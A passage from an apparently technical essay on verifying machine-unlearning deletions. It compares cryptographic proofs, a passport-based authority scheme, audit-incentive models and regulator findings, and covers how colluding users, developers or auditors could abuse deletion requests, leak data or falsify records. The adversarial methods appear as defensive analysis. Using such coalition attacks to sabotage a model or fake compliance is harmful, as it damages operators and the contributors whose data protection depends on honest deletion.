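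These steps stop altered and invented records. An altered photograph fails in step 4, because nobody can feasibly find a number that gives it the old fingerprint. Adding a record after submissions close, or removing an honest contributor's record, would change $h_N$.

A false record made before submissions close would still be accepted. A colluding user could commit to a harmful image, the developer could leave it out of training, and the user could later ask for its "removal". This is harder because the target model does not exist yet when the user commits to the image, but the user could prepare the image using a substitute model, as in *Unlearn and Burn*.

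A commitment also does not stop the developer from leaking data or protect against the summary images, which are harmful even though they are honestly recorded.

Commitments could still make a leak useless to the attacker if the operator required everyone to commit to their photographs by a deadline and upload them only afterwards, as in a sealed-bid auction. The colluding user would then have to choose the summary images before the developer had anyone's data to leak. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure for deletion requests. It would not stop a user who makes summaries from related public data, accomplices' photographs or data collected for an earlier version of the model. The custodian would also have to limit how many commitments an account can leave unopened. Otherwise the user could commit to many candidate sets and upload whichever best matched the leaked data.

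### Proving that the deletion program ran

A commitment fixes the data but doesn't show what anyone did with them. Because finished parameters cannot prove that data were removed, researchers use proofs about the computation instead. The operator publishes commitments to its data and model, and a cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed program on them. Others can check the proof without seeing the data or the parameters.

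Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, have the server keep two lists of hashed records, one for training data and one for deleted data. After each deletion, the server proves that:

- the new model is the result of running the agreed unlearning program on the old one
- no record is on both lists
- the list of deleted records has only grown

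The person who requested deletion also receives a proof that their record is on the deleted list and therefore no longer on the training list. The server must give similar proofs whenever it trains on new data, so it cannot secretly put a deleted record back.

Eisenhofer and colleagues define security as a game in which a malicious server chooses every record to add or delete. The server wins if it proves that it deleted a record and still has that record in the training set in a later round. They prove that the server's chance of winning is negligible if the hash function and the proof system are secure. Since the server makes all the choices, the definition seems to cover a developer and operator acting as one server, and even users who help them.

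However, the guarantee applies to a record, which is a photograph plus a unique identifier. If the server adds the same photograph again through a fake or colluding user, the copy counts as a new record. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this case out of scope. They suggest that a public log of additions could expose it in principle, but an honest person might also contribute the same picture. Their method also doesn't prove that the server answers customers with its newest model, which they leave to other methods.

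These records and proofs would not stop a user and developer who both want the deletion to happen. Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented three unlearning programs, including amnesiac unlearning and a form of gradient ascent. If summary images can exploit the agreed program, the developer can run that program, ruin its own model, and still produce a valid proof that it carried out the unlearning as agreed.

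### Distrusting the users as well

In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the company that trains the model may secretly keep the influence of useful data, and data owners may submit altered data or request deletions to make the model worse.

Their method keeps the committed dataset unchanged and gives each record $i$ a bit $b_i$, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if its owner has withdrawn it. The trainer then retrains the model. For linear regression, with $e_i$ as the prediction error on record $i$ and $x_{ij}$ as its $j$-th feature, the gradient for weight $j$ becomes

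$$g_j=\frac{1}{\sum_i b_i}\sum_i b_i\,e_i\,x_{ij}$$

A withdrawn record adds nothing to this sum. The trainer proves that it used the committed data and bits, and each owner signs the commitment to their own bits. In later rounds the trainer has to combine the new bits with the old ones so that a 0 can never return to 1.

A trainer could still cheat by choosing batches of retained data that reproduce the effect of the deleted data. Wang and colleagues therefore select the batches with a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers that the trainer cannot steer and anyone can check. They also propose a proof that flags retained records whose gradients are nearly the same as the deleted record's.

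How to handle the flagged records is an open problem. Wang and colleagues warn that if the trainer removed them too, malicious owners could use deletion requests to get legitimate data removed. A user with the developer's copy of the training set would be well placed to do this, by contributing near-copies of other people's most valuable records and later requesting deletion of those copies.

They accept that their design cannot stop the trainer from secretly leaking data, but think a leak is unlikely because the data give the trainer a competitive advantage. This is plausible for a company that runs its own model, but much less convincing for an outside contractor that hands the model over and moves on to the next client, as in the case Ma and colleagues describe. The design would probably still limit the damage from summary images, but only because it retrains the model.

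### Relying on an authority

Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustErase*, use a trusted authority in place of a cryptographic proof. Their method adds a small trainable component, called an adapter, to a pre-trained network. For a layer with weights $W_0$, the adapted weights are

$$W = W_0 + BCA$$

$B$ and $A$ are trained matrices, and $C$ is a fixed random matrix called a passport. The authority trains one pair of $B$ and $A$ together with many passports, each of which makes the model "forget" a particular class. The provider carries out a deletion by switching to the matching passport, without further training.

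The provider releases the adapter as two matrices, $B' = BC_1$ and $A' = C_2A$, where $C_1C_2 = C$, so that outsiders cannot see the passport. The authority knows $B$ and $A$ and can recover it with their pseudoinverses, $B^\dagger$ and $A^\dagger$, which cancel the multiplication by $B$ and $A$:

$$B^\dagger B'A'A^\dagger = B^\dagger B\,C\,AA^\dagger = C$$

If the result is close enough to the passport for the requested deletion, the authority certifies the model.

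This check shows which passport the provider built into the model, but it doesn't show that the data's influence is gone. The authority trained $B$ and $A$ on all the data, including the classes to be forgotten. In one CIFAR-10 test, a membership inference attack had a success rate of 0.22 after the deletion, compared with 0.14 for a retrained model and 0.96 for the original. On CIFAR-100, the rate was slightly lower than for a retrained model.

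Hendrix and colleagues assume that the authority is honest. The authority also does the initial training, so it is both developer and auditor, and a dishonest one could leak the data and certify a false deletion. The method also requires someone to define the possible deletions before training, and it does not support a separate passport for each image. It therefore poorly suits a contributor who decides a year later to withdraw one photograph.

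The three designs compare as follows. The entries on coalitions are partly inferred, because none of the three papers analyses a user who cooperates with an outside developer.

| | Eisenhofer and colleagues' proof | zkUnlearner | TrustErase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement checked | The server ran the agreed program, and the record is off the training list | The trainer retrained the committed model without the withdrawn data | The released adapter contains the right passport |
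| Who must be honest | Nobody, unless users leave the checking to an auditor | Whoever runs the proof system's one-time setup | The authority |
| Coalitions covered | Developer and operator acting as one server, except for data re-entered under another name | Developer and operator acting as one trainer, with limits on near-copies | None that includes the authority |
| Measured cost | About 4.5 minutes to prove training on 100 records; 1 to 5 minutes to prove the deletion of ten | Under 1 second to prove one training step on 50 records; 0.2 seconds to check | 63 minutes of initial training on CIFAR-10; no training at deletion |
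| Largest model tested | Neural network with 4 hidden neurons | Neural network with 4 inputs, 4 hidden neurons and 4 outputs | ViT-Base, an image model with about 86 million parameters |

Only TrustErase has been applied to a model of realistic size, and it has no cryptographic proof. Eisenhofer and colleagues needed 13.6 minutes to prove the training of a linear model on 554 records with six features each, and found that the time grew in proportion to dataset size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, about 46,000 times as much data. At the same rate, proving the training of even a linear model on it would take over 14 months. Faster proof systems will reduce that time, but an assessor shouldn't accept "we can prove deletion" from an operator of a large network without seeing a proof for that network.

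### Which controls fail against which coalition

The table below applies the controls discussed so far to three coalitions. The user and developer want to damage the model. The developer and operator want to keep using data they claim to have removed. The user and auditor want to obtain other people's data or discredit an honest operator. Text in italics is inferred from how a control works, and the rest comes from experiments or from limits stated by a method's designers.

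| Control | User and developer | Developer and operator | User and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check | Fails, because summary images match the table. *Altered images also pass if the developer falsifies the table.* | *Fails, because they can leave out an honest contributor's fingerprint and refuse the request.* | *Stops altered images, unless the auditor keeps the table.* |
| Accuracy test | A ten-point alarm would have caught every attack that used the developer's data. *Fails if the developer picks the test images.* | *Fails, because an unchanged model keeps its accuracy.* | *Works if the operator runs it on its own images.* |
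| Removal audit | *Fails, because the operator really did remove the images.* | Unreliable, because dishonest providers can pass some tests of a model's outputs. | *Fails, because the auditor can report whatever suits the user.* |
| Proof of unlearning | *Fails, because the harmful deletion comes with a valid proof.* | Exposes a skipped removal, but not data re-entered under another name. | *Works if other people check the proof.* Fails if they rely on this auditor. |
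| Retraining | *Prevents most of the accuracy loss from summary images.* Does not stop a hidden backdoor from emerging. | *Works only if an outsider can confirm that it happened.* | *Limits the damage from leaked data, but not from a false accusation.* |

No one has tested any of these coalitions with two real parties, so even the entries without italics come from simulations or tests of one dishonest party.

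An operator that fears sabotage should therefore start with the accuracy test and the ability to retrain, but a contributor or regulator who doubts the operator needs an audit or a proof.

Several of the failures happen because a member of the coalition keeps the records or runs the test. An operator can prevent these failures without new cryptography.

### Dividing the work

The operator or an outside custodian should keep the fingerprints. The developer should not be able to change them or access the operator's test images. If the operator hires an auditor, someone other than the auditor should hold the fingerprints, so that a dishonest auditor cannot falsify them to support a false report.

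Limiting the developer's access to the data is harder, because training uses the whole set. But the developer's employees rarely need to copy all of it. The operator can provide a computing environment in which they start training runs and inspect a small sample but cannot download the rest. The sample has to be very small to prevent this attack, which still worked with 2% of CIFAR-10. It is safer to give the developer no real data until submissions have closed.

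The operator should also log who opened or exported which records and when. A bribed employee with a legitimate reason to use the data may leave nothing unusual in the log, as the Coinbase case suggests. The log could still help the operator narrow the search for the source of a leak and show that a request was abusive. Since a colluding user may wait a year before asking for deletion, the operator should keep the logs for as long as contributors can make such requests.

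Many of these duties belong in the contract with the developer. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract when a company processes personal data on another's behalf. Under that contract, the developer must:

- follow the operator's documented instructions
- keep the data secure and bind its staff to confidentiality
- obtain authorisation before using subcontractors
- help the operator respond to people's requests, including requests for erasure
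- delete or return the data when the work ends
- give the operator the information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and allow inspections

The duty to delete the data at the end comes too late to prevent this attack. An operator should therefore add terms that cover the submission period, such as a ban on the developer's staff contributing data, separate custody of the fingerprints and immediate notice of any leak.

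Article 28 may not apply if the developer collects the data for its own purposes and then sells the finished model. Ma and colleagues' description leaves this possibility open, since the developer hands over ownership of the model only after training. If Article 28 doesn't apply, the operator would have to negotiate similar terms itself.

### How inspections and fines affect compliance

Contracts and proofs matter less if nobody checks them. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models how an operator responds to the threat of inspection. It gives the example of Everalbum, a photo-storage company that kept personal data after users had asked for deletion.

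In their model, the operator chooses ε, the measure of how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. Thorough removal (a small ε) reduces the model's accuracy, while careless removal is easier to detect. An auditor makes $m$ inspections at a cost of $c$ each, and the operator pays a fine $p$ if any of them finds a problem. In the simplest version, the chance of detection is

$$1-e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

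With three inspections, the auditor detects a problem 95% of the time if ε = 1 but only 26% of the time if ε = 0.1.

More inspections and higher fines both lead the operator to remove data more thoroughly, with diminishing returns. A less obvious result concerns the auditor, which in this model values its income from fines as well as compliance. When inspections are unannounced, its best number of inspections for a given ε, as long as $p\varepsilon > c$, is

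$$m^*=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{c}$$

If a fine equals the cost of 20 inspections, the auditor should make about seven inspections when ε = 0.2 and only three when ε = 1. Removal is more careless at ε = 1 and so easier to spot. Three inspections detect it 95% of the time, compared with 75% for seven inspections at ε = 0.2. Operators in the model become more careless as deletion requests increase, so an auditor may do best to inspect less when requests are numerous and fines are high.

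Lin and colleagues also find that an auditor always does better, counting income from fines, by announcing the level of inspection in advance. But if the auditor gives enough weight to money, the announcement leads to fewer inspections and less thorough removal, so a regulator that cares mainly about compliance should check its priorities before adopting this approach.

The model relies on optimistic assumptions about audits, namely that every inspection is as powerful as the theory allows and that inspections fail independently. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that real tests of the same model may share errors. In their simulations, even an operator that already met the minimum standard for a corrected model, ε = 0.1, would face a 39% chance of a fine after five inspections.

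The model does not allow for collusion. Its only players are one operator and one honest auditor, with no separate developer and no malicious users. A simple extension shows why this matters. Suppose that there is a probability $q$ that someone hides the evidence, for example because the developer has falsified the records or the auditor has taken a bribe. The chance of detection becomes

$$(1-q)\left(1-e^{-m\varepsilon}\right)$$

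If $q$ is one half, no number of inspections can raise the chance of detection above 50%. Higher fines may not help much either, because they also increase the bribe an operator would be willing to pay. Separate custody of the records reduces $q$.

Collusion between a user and the developer would also affect operators' incentives to remove data. In Lin and colleagues' model, operators remove data less thoroughly when removal lowers accuracy more. Harmful deletion requests increase that loss, so an operator that has suffered one might start to neglect honest requests too.

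### What regulators found

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities across the European Economic Area reviewed how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the authorities' work, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). In its announcement of the findings, the EDPB describes erasure as one of the most frequently exercised rights under the GDPR.

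The authorities judged overall compliance to be "average" and identified seven recurring problems:

- no documented and up-to-date procedure for handling requests
- too little staff training
- too little information for the people making requests
- misuse of, and uncertainty about, the grounds for refusal
- difficulty in setting retention periods
- difficulty in deleting data from back-ups
- weak anonymisation in place of deletion

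None of the seven is specific to trained models, but models have a problem much like the one with back-ups. Keeping old versions of a model helps an operator investigate an attack, but those versions also retain the influence of all the data the operator has since deleted. The operator should restrict access to them and set a date for destroying them.

The organisations described their own practices, and each authority chose which ones to contact, so the "average" rating is not an estimate of how many organisations break the law. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 began by gathering facts.

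Fines seem to be rare. Lin and colleagues cite the privacy group noyb's figure that only 1.3% of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. In their model, such a low expected penalty gives operators little reason to remove data thoroughly.

The EDPB recommends that organisations write down the steps and deadlines for erasure requests and who is responsible for handling and recording them. If a service outsources training, that document should also name who keeps the fingerprints, who tests the changed model and who can order a retraining. None of these people should work for the developer.
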